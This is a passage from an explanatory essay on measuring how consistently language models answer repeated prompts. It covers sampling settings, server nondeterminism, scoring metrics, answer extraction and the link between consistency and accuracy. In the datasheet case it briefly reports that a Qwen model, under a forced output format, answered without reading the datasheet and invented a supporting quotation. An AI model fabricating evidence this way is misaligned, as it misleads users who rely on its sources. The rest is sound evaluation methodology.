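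Some of those 47 may not have ignored the setting. Parikh counted a model as obeying it if the number of different answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. A model that gives the same answer every time already has the lowest possible value, 0.25, so its value can't fall. This might explain why Akimitsu lists Claude models running without reasoning among those that obey temperature, although a gateway that drops the setting would produce the same conflict between the two papers.

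Some models that did respond moved a long way in the ranking. WizardLM-2 had the fifth-most unusual answers of all 105 models at temperature 1, with a score of 3.04 bits. At temperature 0, its score dropped to 0.94 bits and its answers were the most conventional of all. Its most probable answers were ordinary, and its unusual ones came from random sampling. Across all the models, the rankings at the two temperatures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.79.

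### Reasoning is also a setting

Parikh also tested 25 hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning. They averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, which means that the answers without reasoning were about a third less common among the other models' answers. Reasoning made 22 of the 25 more conventional. Parikh did not report whether reasoning also makes a model repeat itself more often, but varied answers and rare ones are closely linked, so repeat consistency probably changes too.

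Reasoning before answering makes a model more consistent if most of its reasoning texts reach the same conclusion, and less consistent if small early differences lead them to different conclusions. In the refund example, the model draws its answer directly from two probabilities. A reasoning model first writes several hundred tokens, and by the end of them the answer may be almost certain. But if 73% of its reasoning texts lead to "deny" and the rest lead to "approve", two runs will still agree only 61% of the time.

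Providers usually let users choose how much a model reasons, with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", but the same label produces different amounts of reasoning in different models. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) ran two models at "medium" on the same database questions, with the same documentation and tools. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,050 reasoning tokens per question, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 350.

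A higher reasoning label may not produce more reasoning, even within one model. In Frohn's study, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 716 reasoning tokens at "medium" and 417 at "high", and he found the same pattern when he repeated the test. Providers also change how much reasoning a label represents. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, and advises developers to retest the levels.

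Default settings also differ between models, so keeping the defaults does not equalise the settings. The default effort level is "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol and "high" for Claude Opus 5. If a request doesn't mention reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without it and Opus 5 runs with it, so a researcher who compares the two with unchanged code is comparing different reasoning modes as well as different models.

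### Why temperature zero does not give identical runs

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that runs can differ even when a model applies a temperature of 0, although the token choice is then deterministic in theory. The differences come from the arithmetic that produces the logits.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

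Thinking Machines argues that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because a server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. One user's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service, though not on what they write. Another common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but according to Thinking Machines, the calculations behind a model's answer normally give the same result for the same input.

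Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8. Pairwise agreement on the complete text is therefore at most 0.08, although the stated birthplaces barely differ.

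When the company replaced the software with a version that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new version is slower, though. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Providers that want fast answers therefore have little reason to offer it by default.

Thinking Machines explains that caching can also change the order of the additions. A server may store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again, which splits the request into stored and new parts. In a repeat test the researcher sends the same prompt many times, so the later runs may add the numbers in a different order from the first.

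These rounding differences are tiny. They can change which of two tokens ranks higher when their logits differ by 0.001, but are unlikely to when they differ by 5. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across different chips, batch sizes and models. It was smaller in models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and in models that write shorter answers, which have fewer tokens where the text can diverge. The paper concludes that differences between models on benchmarks are more likely to come from their probabilities or the length of their answers than from this noise.

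That conclusion probably holds for accuracy, where small errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but it is less reassuring for consistency at temperature 0, where only noise can make two runs differ. A score at that setting mostly measures how often the model's top choices are nearly tied and how noisy its server is. Atil and colleagues saw the server's effect with Llama-3-8B, whose outputs at temperature 0 varied between runs when it was hosted but not when they ran it locally.

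Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee repeatable outputs. According to *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Google's Gemini service and Groq, a company that hosts open models, describe their seed setting as best-effort. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that providers are also likely to send successive requests to different chips, and reports that GPT-4.1's probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks.

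### When the service changes

Providers can also change the default settings. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models in 2025, to improve answers and reduce errors when models use tools. The change removes some very unlikely tokens, so its effect on most consistency scores is probably small. But anyone who relied on the default and tested a Claude model before and after the change used two different top_p values, even if their code stayed the same.

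Anthropic announced this change. Unannounced changes would be harder to notice, but the best evidence about them is mildly reassuring. Parikh compared the answers 41 models gave in July 2026 with those they gave in September and October. The pooled answers from the two periods differed barely more than two random halves of the same data do. This rules out a large shift across the whole group over three months, but averaging could hide changes in a single model.

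The choice of host can affect the score more than the date does. Parikh ran one version of Nvidia's Nemotron model both on local hardware, with its weights rounded to 8 bits, and through a provider. The local copy scored 3.57 bits and the hosted one 1.90, and their most common answers matched on only 58 of the 96 prompts. He does not trace the cause, and the set-ups may have differed in several ways, so he declines to compare local scores with hosted ones.

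### Models as served or models under matched settings

Researchers can reasonably test each model with its provider's default sampling and reasoning settings, or run every model under matched settings, such as temperature 1 with reasoning off.

Testing a model as served shows how consistently it behaves for someone who uses it through that provider now. The shop needs to know this before it lets a model handle refunds. If a provider makes its model steadier by choosing a low temperature, the shop's customers benefit just as they would from better training. But the result describes the whole service. Parikh says that the scores of the models that ignored his temperature setting do not separate the provider's defaults from the effects of training. The result can also go out of date when a default changes, so a report should give the date, provider and reasoning level alongside it.

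Matched settings show which model concentrates its probability more on one answer when the same rule picks the tokens. Anyone who wants to know what a training method did to a model needs this comparison. For example, in Parikh's results for two versions of DeepSeek's V3 at the same requested temperature, the March 2025 version (v3-0324) gave eight identical answers on 35 of the 96 prompts, while v3.2 did so on 7. Both versions come from the same base model, so the difference arose in later training.

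Setting two models to the same temperature does not make them equally random. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, it needs a temperature of 2 to behave as the other does at 1. At the same temperature, its output distribution is sharper, and researchers have to judge whether to treat that as part of the model's character or as a matter of scale. This judgement matters less if they test several temperatures, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did, because if one model is steadier at every temperature above zero, the result does not depend on which temperature they choose.

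Matching settings also excludes some models, since a comparison at temperature 0 can't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose temperature is fixed. A researcher could instead set the adjustable models to the fixed model's default temperature, if the provider publishes it, but would then have to match top_p and the amount of reasoning too.

Readers can't use a table that mixes the two approaches to answer either question. Suppose it lists one model at temperature 0 and another at its provider's default, because the second model doesn't accept temperature 0. The shop can't tell from the first score what to expect, since it would probably use that model's default. Comparing the two scores also doesn't show which model has more concentrated probabilities, because a different rule picked each model's tokens.

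Studies often use different sampling settings for different models, but this is not always a problem. Ye used temperature 0 for two models and the providers' defaults for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not accept the setting. But he mainly compares different ways of giving the same model its documentation, and he treats the four models as separate experiments. Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents also used different temperature settings for different models, but it ranks the models against each other, so the settings could affect the ranking.

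If only some models accept a temperature setting, the researcher can run those models twice, once at their defaults and once at the matched settings. The as-served table then includes all the models, and the matched table includes only the adjustable ones.

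## How do answer length and output format enter the score?

Every consistency score is calculated from text. When the shop runs its refund prompt twice, a scorer (a program, another model or a person) has to decide whether the two replies count as the same behaviour. The scorer first picks out the part of each reply that matters, or keeps the whole reply. It then compares the two and labels them "same" or "different", often by checking whether a similarity score reaches a cut-off. A model's style can affect all of these steps. Long replies change the comparison, and unusual formatting can make the scorer pick out the wrong part or nothing at all.

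### How length changes a text comparison

Suppose three models each reply twice to the customer with the 35-day-old kettle. A program compares each model's two replies by word overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both replies divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | First run | Second run | Word overlap | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
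| Brief | "No, the limit is 30 days." | "No, the limit is 30 days." | 6/6 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Detailed | "No, the limit is 30 days. The manufacturer may repair a faulty kettle." | "No, the limit is 30 days. Unused items sometimes qualify for store credit." | 6/19 = 0.32 | Yes |
| Polite | "Thank you for contacting us about your recent purchase. Your refund request is approved." | "Thank you for contacting us about your recent purchase. Your refund request is denied." | 12/14 = 0.86 | No |

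The brief and detailed models' answers are equally stable in substance, but the detailed model scores far lower, only because it adds a different remark each time. The polite model reverses its decision but still scores 0.86, because every word except the last stays the same.

Edit distance has a similar weakness. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Six changes turn the polite model's 88-character approval into a denial, so a similarity score that adjusts for length is 1 − 6/88, or 0.93. Edit distance also depends on word order, so a model that makes the same three points in a different order gets a low score.

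Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists match. It handles synonyms better. But a single list represents the whole reply, so reversing a decision in a long reply may barely change the list.

A contradiction check uses a model trained to detect whether one statement implies or contradicts another. It should catch the polite model's reversal and pass the detailed model, whose two remarks don't conflict. However, longer replies contain more claims that could conflict. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of conflicting with the other run, replies with 5 claims are free of conflict 90% of the time, and replies with 20 claims only 67% of the time. Some stricter checks require each reply to imply the other. The detailed model would fail these because its first reply doesn't mention store credit.

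Longer answers can raise or lower a consistency score, depending on whether the extra text repeats between runs and how the scorer compares it.

### Four text metrics at three thresholds

Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, repeatedly asked several models 40 cybersecurity interview questions, of which 33 asked for information and 7 described a situation. They used four metrics together to compare each pair of replies: word overlap, cosine similarity (which compares texts as lists of numbers), edit distance, and a Python tool called Sequence Matcher, which looks for stretches of text that both replies share. The last two depend on word order and tend to penalise rewording, so the researchers gave them lower cut-offs.

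A question passed if at least 80% of its pairs passed, and a model passed if at least 80% of its questions did. The researchers varied both the cut-offs and the number of metrics that a pair had to satisfy. Two older models always returned identical text, which left five to compare. These are the results for the information questions:

| Threshold | Cut-off for word overlap and cosine | Cut-off for edit distance and Sequence Matcher | Models passing on at least one metric | On at least two | On all four |
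|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 5 | Most | 0 |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thus, all five models or none of them can be rated consistent on the same replies. At the medium threshold, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 passed on two metrics, and Gemini passed on only one. On the situation questions, only GPT-4o mini passed at that threshold, and only on one metric.

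One question shows the effect of varying detail. When asked which response codes a web application can return, GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave some of their most similar replies, but Cohere's model had its lowest scores of the whole test on the two metrics that depend on order. Patwardhan and colleagues read its replies and found the same explanations in more or less detail, much like those of the detailed model in the example.

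The paper suggests treating word overlap and cosine similarity as measures of consistent information, and the other two as measures of consistent explanation. The polite model is a counterexample, since its word overlap is high even though the information that matters changes. The average word overlaps, from 74% to 90%, are also surprisingly high for reworded paragraphs. The paper does not specify whether the program compared sets of words or sets of letters. Comparing letters would make these averages easier to explain, because almost any two long English texts use most of the alphabet and would score well.

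### What people count as consistent

If the metrics disagree, one way to choose between them is to ask people. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,976 people in the United States to rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning. The researchers took 50 questions about short stories from a standard dataset and 50 real prompts from chatbot users. They randomly assigned each prompt to one of three small open models, which answered it ten times. Ten replies make 45 pairs, so the 100 prompts produced 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were distinct.

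Each participant rated five pairs on a six-point scale. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. A prompt's consistency is the average over its pairs. The raters agreed moderately well (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers calculated this after dropping the extreme ratings, which probably raised it.

They then checked how well four automatic metrics ranked the pairs compared with people. BLEU and ROUGE measure overlapping words and phrases. BERTScore compares the words by their embeddings, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares embeddings of whole texts. Across all pairs, the rank correlations with the human ratings were close together, from 0.71 to 0.75. They differed much more between models:

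| Model | Story questions: words or tokens per reply | Correlation with people | Real prompts: words or tokens per reply | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 37 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 46 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 134 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

For both kinds of prompt, all four metrics agreed least with people's ratings when scoring Mistral, which wrote the longest replies. The real prompts also produced longer replies and lower correlations than the story questions. Length may not be the whole cause, since each model answered different prompts and real prompts are more open-ended. But a metric that works well for a model with short replies may be much less reliable when replies are long.

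A high correlation with human ratings doesn't make a metric reliable for comparing models either. If a metric ranked every model's pairs as people do but subtracted 0.2 from every Mistral score, its rank correlation within each model would be perfect, and Mistral would still look less consistent than it is.

Wu and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't compare texts. At each token, it calculates four measures of the model's confidence from its logits or probabilities, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. It takes the maximum, minimum, average and sum of each measure over the reply, then combines these 16 numbers using weights fitted to the human ratings. The resulting score correlated with people's judgements at 0.82, compared with 0.81 for USE, the best existing metric. Scoring 1,000 replies took 0.0044 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for USE.

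The method requires access to the logits, which rules out many commercial models. It may also depend on reply length. The selection procedure most often chose the maximum entropy and the sum of the log probabilities. Both tend to change as a reply gets longer, because each extra token is another chance for high uncertainty and adds a term to the sum.

This may reflect how people rate similarity. The six-point scale comes from earlier research on comparing sentences, and its top level is for texts that mean exactly the same. Two replies that share a decision but add different details belong lower on the scale, so people would probably also rate the detailed model below the brief one. Their ratings are a good standard for judging whether whole replies mean the same thing, but the shop needs to know whether customers get the same decision.

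### Comparing decisions or claims instead of whole texts

The simplest way to keep length from affecting the score is to extract the decision from each answer and compare only the decisions. In the kettle example, the brief and detailed models would both score 1 and the polite model 0. This method requires a list of possible decisions, which is easy to write for refunds and hard for open-ended advice. It also ignores the reasons, so a model that denies the refund because of the time limit in one run and because of a missing receipt in the next would count as perfectly consistent.

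When the explanation matters, the scorer can break each reply into separate claims and check them one by one. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for hallucinations (invented facts) in models that answer questions about images. One of the paper's metrics judges the reply as a whole and can penalise wordy models such as Gemini, because a longer reply is more likely to set off a detector. In the claim-by-claim check, Gemini did not look substantially more prone to hallucination than GPT. The study measures errors rather than consistency, but longer replies can inflate a count of conflicts between runs in the same way.

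Claim-by-claim scores usually report the share of claims that stay the same, so padding can hide an important change. If a reply contains 20 claims and only the decision changes, 95% of the claims are stable. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the decision separately. Checking claims also takes more computation, because another model has to split every reply into claims and compare them. That model can make mistakes at both stages.

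### Finding the answer in the text

Comparing decisions removes most of the effect of length, but a program then has to find the decision in each answer. Multiple-choice questions make this easier because the answer should be a single letter, which is simple to compare, although the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of options. With free text, the program also has to recognise that "2.00" and "2$" can be the same answer. Strict string matching treats them as different because their characters are not identical.

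Researchers often tell the model to end with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and use a regular expression, a kind of search pattern, to find what follows. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 36 open models and 15 tasks. They compared the results with labels from another language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The table shows how far the search pattern and the matching rule moved four of the models:

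| Model | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Due to failing to find the answer | Due to failing to match it | Change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Maths problems | -30.4 | -29.0 | -1.4 | Down 13 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | -23.8 | -0.5 | -23.3 | Down 18 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Answers from a passage | -28.7 | 0.0 | -28.7 | Down 2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | -0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6 |

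On the maths problems, Llama-3 70B left out the required format more than 60% of the time. Gemma-3 27B followed the format when answering from a passage, but often wrote so much after "Final answer:" that the text didn't match the short reference answer. Length can therefore affect the score even after extraction. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that, on a general-knowledge test, Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B when answers were scored with a search pattern but lost when people or a language model judged them. The report attributes such differences to bold, italic or boxed text that the patterns miss.

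These figures are for accuracy, and the effect on consistency can differ. If a program misreads a model's answer the same way every time, accuracy falls but repeat consistency does not. Consistency falls when the format varies between runs, so the program finds the answer in one run and misses it in the next. A program can also create false agreement, for example by picking up the "30" in "30 days" whether the model approves or denies the refund.

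*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program that reads a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but the program would read it as 1. A model that wrote "1.000" in one run and "1000" in the next would appear to have changed its answer.

The score also depends on what the program does when it finds no answer. *ABCD* (2026) tries several search patterns in turn and picks a random answer if the model hasn't given one. This is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy, because it gives the model the score of a guess, but in a consistency test it would make a model that never answers look inconsistent. Recording a separate "no answer" label would make the same model look perfectly consistent, much as counting refusals as answers does.

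Extraction programs may be especially likely to miss answers from wordy models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses by hand and found that its program extracted an answer from 98.7%. In 31% of the failures it examined, the answer was somewhere in thousands of tokens with no clear marker. Another 47% contained several contradictory answers. The study leaves all the failures out of its accuracy figures, but contradictory answers within one response may be what a consistency test is meant to find.

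Extracting answers more accurately doesn't always change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored models on Korean questions with an improved extraction program, and the rankings in each category stayed nearly the same. The researchers then examined 160 responses in which the program still found no answer. Only 2 contained a valid one, so most of the remaining failures were real failures to answer.

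### The datasheet case

A capable model can also look erratic because it skips a formality. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied agents that extract values such as supply voltage from the datasheets of electronic components. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B to find the same 25 values, three times each. The agent had tools for searching and reading the datasheet, and had to submit its answer by calling another tool. A run passed if the answer matched the datasheet.

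Claude and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 items in every round. Qwen passed 23, then 19, then 15, and only 13 items got the same verdict in all three rounds. From these verdicts alone, a reader would conclude that Qwen often misreads datasheets, and different ones each time.

The run logs suggest another explanation. Qwen failed 18 times in the three rounds, and 17 of those runs timed out or ended without a submitted answer. It was right in 57 of the 58 runs where it submitted one. Ye and Lin trace the problem to a known fault in how the software that runs Qwen handles its reasoning mode. The model plans the final tool call in its hidden reasoning, then ends its turn without making the call.

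They repeated the test with reasoning switched off:

| Qwen3.6-27B | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed in each round, out of 25 | 23, 19, 15 | 25, 24, 24 |
| Runs with no submitted answer | 1, 6, 10 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Items with the same verdict in all rounds | 13 | 24 |
| Average time per item | 130 seconds | 64 seconds |

Switching reasoning off changes both how the model works and how it submits its answer, so the comparison alone can't separate the two effects. But together with the 57 correct answers out of 58, it is good evidence that the values Qwen found were stable. Ye and Lin attribute the instability to the deployment rather than to the model's ability. An engineer who uses Qwen with those settings still gets no answer in 23% of runs, so the low score is accurate for the service as a whole. It does not show that the values Qwen finds in the datasheet vary from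 run to run.

Forcing the model to write its output in a fixed format could prevent such failures, but it caused a worse problem when Ye and Lin tried it earlier with another version of Qwen. The setting restricted the model to the answer format from its first token, so it couldn't produce the token that starts a tool call. The model filled in the form without opening the datasheet and invented a quotation to support its answer. The answer still passed the check because its values were right. With the Claude models, the same setting applied only to the final message, so the tools still worked. A format rule that looks identical for all models can therefore change how one of them behaves.

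The study also shows how literal string matching can be. To check the answer key, a second annotator wrote a new version from the datasheets, with "min 1.7" where the original had "1.7". When the researchers scored the same stored answers against the new key, prefixes like "min" turned four passes into failures.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Paraphrase consistency raises the same problem, because a new prompt can change a model's format without changing its answer. Early studies mostly treated the resulting differences as instability in the model. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options and replaced the letters with emojis. One 13-billion-parameter model answered 57.1% of the original questions correctly, but answered only 37.6% correctly in all three versions. The test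 read a single token as the answer, so it marked a response wrong if it began with any other word.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For each scoring method, they ranked the models under every template and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings.

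| Benchmark | Agreement between rankings, usual rules | Agreement between rankings, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science, multiple choice) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science, multiple choice) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The multiple-choice rows compare the same four open models under both scoring methods. One of them, Gemma-2, had accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranging from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates with the usual scoring rules, a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

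MATH is an exception, because its automatic rules simplify expressions and check whether they are mathematically equal. These rules gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so the problem is rigid rules, and a well-designed program can score answers as well as a language model.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the usual rules there compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of matching strings, while the judge reads an answer the model has written. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own way rather than from better matching.

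Individual answers can also vary when rankings are stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Even these figures may overstate consistency, since two different wrong answers count as agreement. Hua and colleagues make a good case that rigid scoring exaggerates differences in accuracy and ranking between prompts, but they still found a lot of real variation on hard questions when humans checked the answers.

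*JudgeSense*, the benchmark for judges described earlier, argues that a judge used in place of rules can also be sensitive to its instructions, so researchers have to measure its stability before relying on it. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with a second judge and got almost the same scores. That shows that the two judges agree, but it doesn't show whether changing a judge's instructions would change the scores.

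### Checking the extractor for each model

An extractor can work well on average and still favour one model. To avoid the expense of a large judge, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small one, with 210 million parameters, which takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop. It was as accurate as much larger judges. But on maths problems, it correctly judged 97.4% of the answers from LFM-2 0.7B and only 83.5% of those from Ministral-3 14B.

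Differences of this size could badly distort a consistency score. Suppose each of two models gives the same answers on every run, and a judge marks each answer as right or wrong. If the judge's errors were independent between runs, two runs would appear to agree 95% of the time for the first model and 72% for the second. The real effect is probably smaller, because a judge is likely to make the same mistake about similar text. The effect would be largest for a model that often rephrases its answers.

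The remedy is to validate the extractor on each model's responses. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a language model only to extract the answer, and ordinary code to judge whether it was correct. It reports a manual check of 90 responses for each model on each task, with agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

They also corrected for the remaining errors with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small hand-checked sample to adjust the result from a large automatic one. For a consistency score, a program might find that a model's runs agree on 80% of all pairs. On 100 pairs that a person also checks, the program finds agreement in 78 and the person in 84. The program is 6 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 86%. With only 100 pairs, the correction could be wrong by several points, which matters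 if the models' scores are close.

The main drawback is the human time required. At 90 responses per model and task, comparing ten models on three tasks means checking 2,700 responses by hand. Each new model also needs its own checks, because a model that formats its answers differently may cause errors that the earlier checks did not reveal.

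## Can consistency be separated from capability?

When a question has only one correct answer, a model that always answers it correctly also answers it consistently. A more capable model may therefore score higher on consistency only because it is more accurate.

Low accuracy doesn't guarantee anything. Two runs agree if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer, so pairwise agreement also depends on how varied the wrong answers are:

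| Share of runs that are right | Agreement if every wrong answer is different | Agreement if the wrong answer is always the same |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Wrong answers hardly affect the consistency score at 90% accuracy, but they determine nearly all of it at 10%. When the questions are far too hard for a model, it may guess differently in every run, or it may have one fixed misconception. If the shop's refund model took the return period to be 45 days instead of 30, it would approve the refund for the 35-day-old kettle every time.

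### How closely consistency follows capability

Consistency and capability can be closely linked across models of very different strength. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) had language models judge contests between other models and measured how consistently each judge picked the same winner. It found a correlation of 0.91 between this consistency and the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on people's votes on pairs of answers. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, a model's Elo score accounts for about 83% of the variation in its consistency.

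The paper recommends the measure as a substitute for Elo scores that takes fewer resources to obtain. But a score that can stand in for capability adds little information to a capability ranking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study consistency itself. Two models of similar capability may still differ in consistency, even if the two measures correlate across a wide range of models.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, looked at the link within each model. He gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test where each question requires combining facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. Each model worked as an agent with tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. It attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs across the four models. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the agent took on each question.

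| Model | Correct overall | Average number of different sequences in ten runs | Correct on questions with one or two sequences | Correct on questions with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Every model was more accurate on the questions where it kept to one or two sequences. Accuracy and consistency were less closely linked across models. The two most accurate models were also the most consistent, but Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemini even though its sequences varied more.

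Mehta reports a temperature of 0.7 for all four models, but Parikh, in the census of one-word answers, found that temperature made no difference to the Claude models or to GPT models from GPT-5 on. The setting may therefore have had its intended effect on only some of the four, which complicates comparisons between them. This doesn't matter when Mehta compares one model's steady questions with its varied ones, since the same settings apply to both.

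### Does the link survive a control for difficulty?

Hard questions could make an agent both less accurate and less steady, and the two would then go together even if neither affected the other. To check this, Mehta averaged each question's accuracy over the four models and sorted the questions into three groups. The gap in this table is a model's accuracy on its steady questions minus its accuracy on its varied ones:

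| Group | Average accuracy of the four models | Questions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 80% | 132 | From -0.5 (Claude) to 16.5 (Gemini) |
| Medium | 40% to 79% | 32 | From 7 to 34 |
| Hard | Below 40% | 36 | Negative for three of the four models |

On hard questions, three models were thus more often wrong when their answers were consistent. Much of this apparent evidence that models out of their depth are consistently wrong comes from the scoring. Mehta's main rule marks an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. "Pasek and Paul" is therefore marked wrong when the reference is "Pasek & Paul", as is "Kelly Osbourne" when the reference is "Kelly Lee Osbourne". A model that gives such a correct answer ten times is scored as consistently wrong.

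The four models gave steady answers to hard questions in 61 cases, 52 of which counted as wrong under the rule. One annotator judged about 30% of those 52 to be correct answers in a different form. The rest, perhaps 36 cases, were real errors that a model repeated. When Mehta rescored the hard questions by the share of words an answer has in common with the reference, the gaps were positive for all four models, at 9 to 16 points. He therefore calls the reversal an artefact.

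With difficulty held constant, a higher number of sequences was still correlated with lower accuracy for three models. The correlation was -0.49 for Gemini but only -0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, or less than 3% of the variation. It was 0.01 for Claude, which Mehta attributes to a ceiling effect, since Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, leaving little variation to explain.

The control for difficulty is also somewhat too strong. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so holding difficulty constant removes some of the variation in accuracy that consistency is supposed to predict. Averaging over only the other three models would avoid this. On this evidence, difficulty explains most of the link between consistency and accuracy, though a weak link probably remains for most models.

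### Consistent wrong answers

In Mehta's study, the models took a consistent series of actions but reached a wrong majority answer on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, but part of its consistency came from repeating the same mistakes.

Repeated mistakes limit the gain from running an agent several times. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta contrasts this with an earlier study, where voting brought gains of 5 to 17 points on questions the model reasoned through without tools. He attributes the smaller gain to early wrong steps, which commit an agent to a wrong path and recur in other runs.

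Answering only when all three runs agreed helped more, at the cost of leaving many questions unanswered:

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For three of the models, agreement between runs is a useful sign that the answer is right, though about one in eight unanimous answers is still wrong. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2% on the 48% of questions that met this requirement.

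Mehta found that agreement was almost no guide to whether Gemini's answers were correct, even though the number of different action sequences predicted Gemini's errors better than it predicted any other model's. Whether consistency indicates correctness therefore depends on the model and on which behaviour is checked for consistency. Two models that agree with themselves equally often are not necessarily equally likely to be right.

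Consistency still predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. On a subset of 100 questions, Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. He then measured how often each signal identified the wrong answer in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, where guessing gives 50%. Behavioural consistency scored 65% to 74%, and stated confidence scored 48% to 55%.

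### The Princeton agent study

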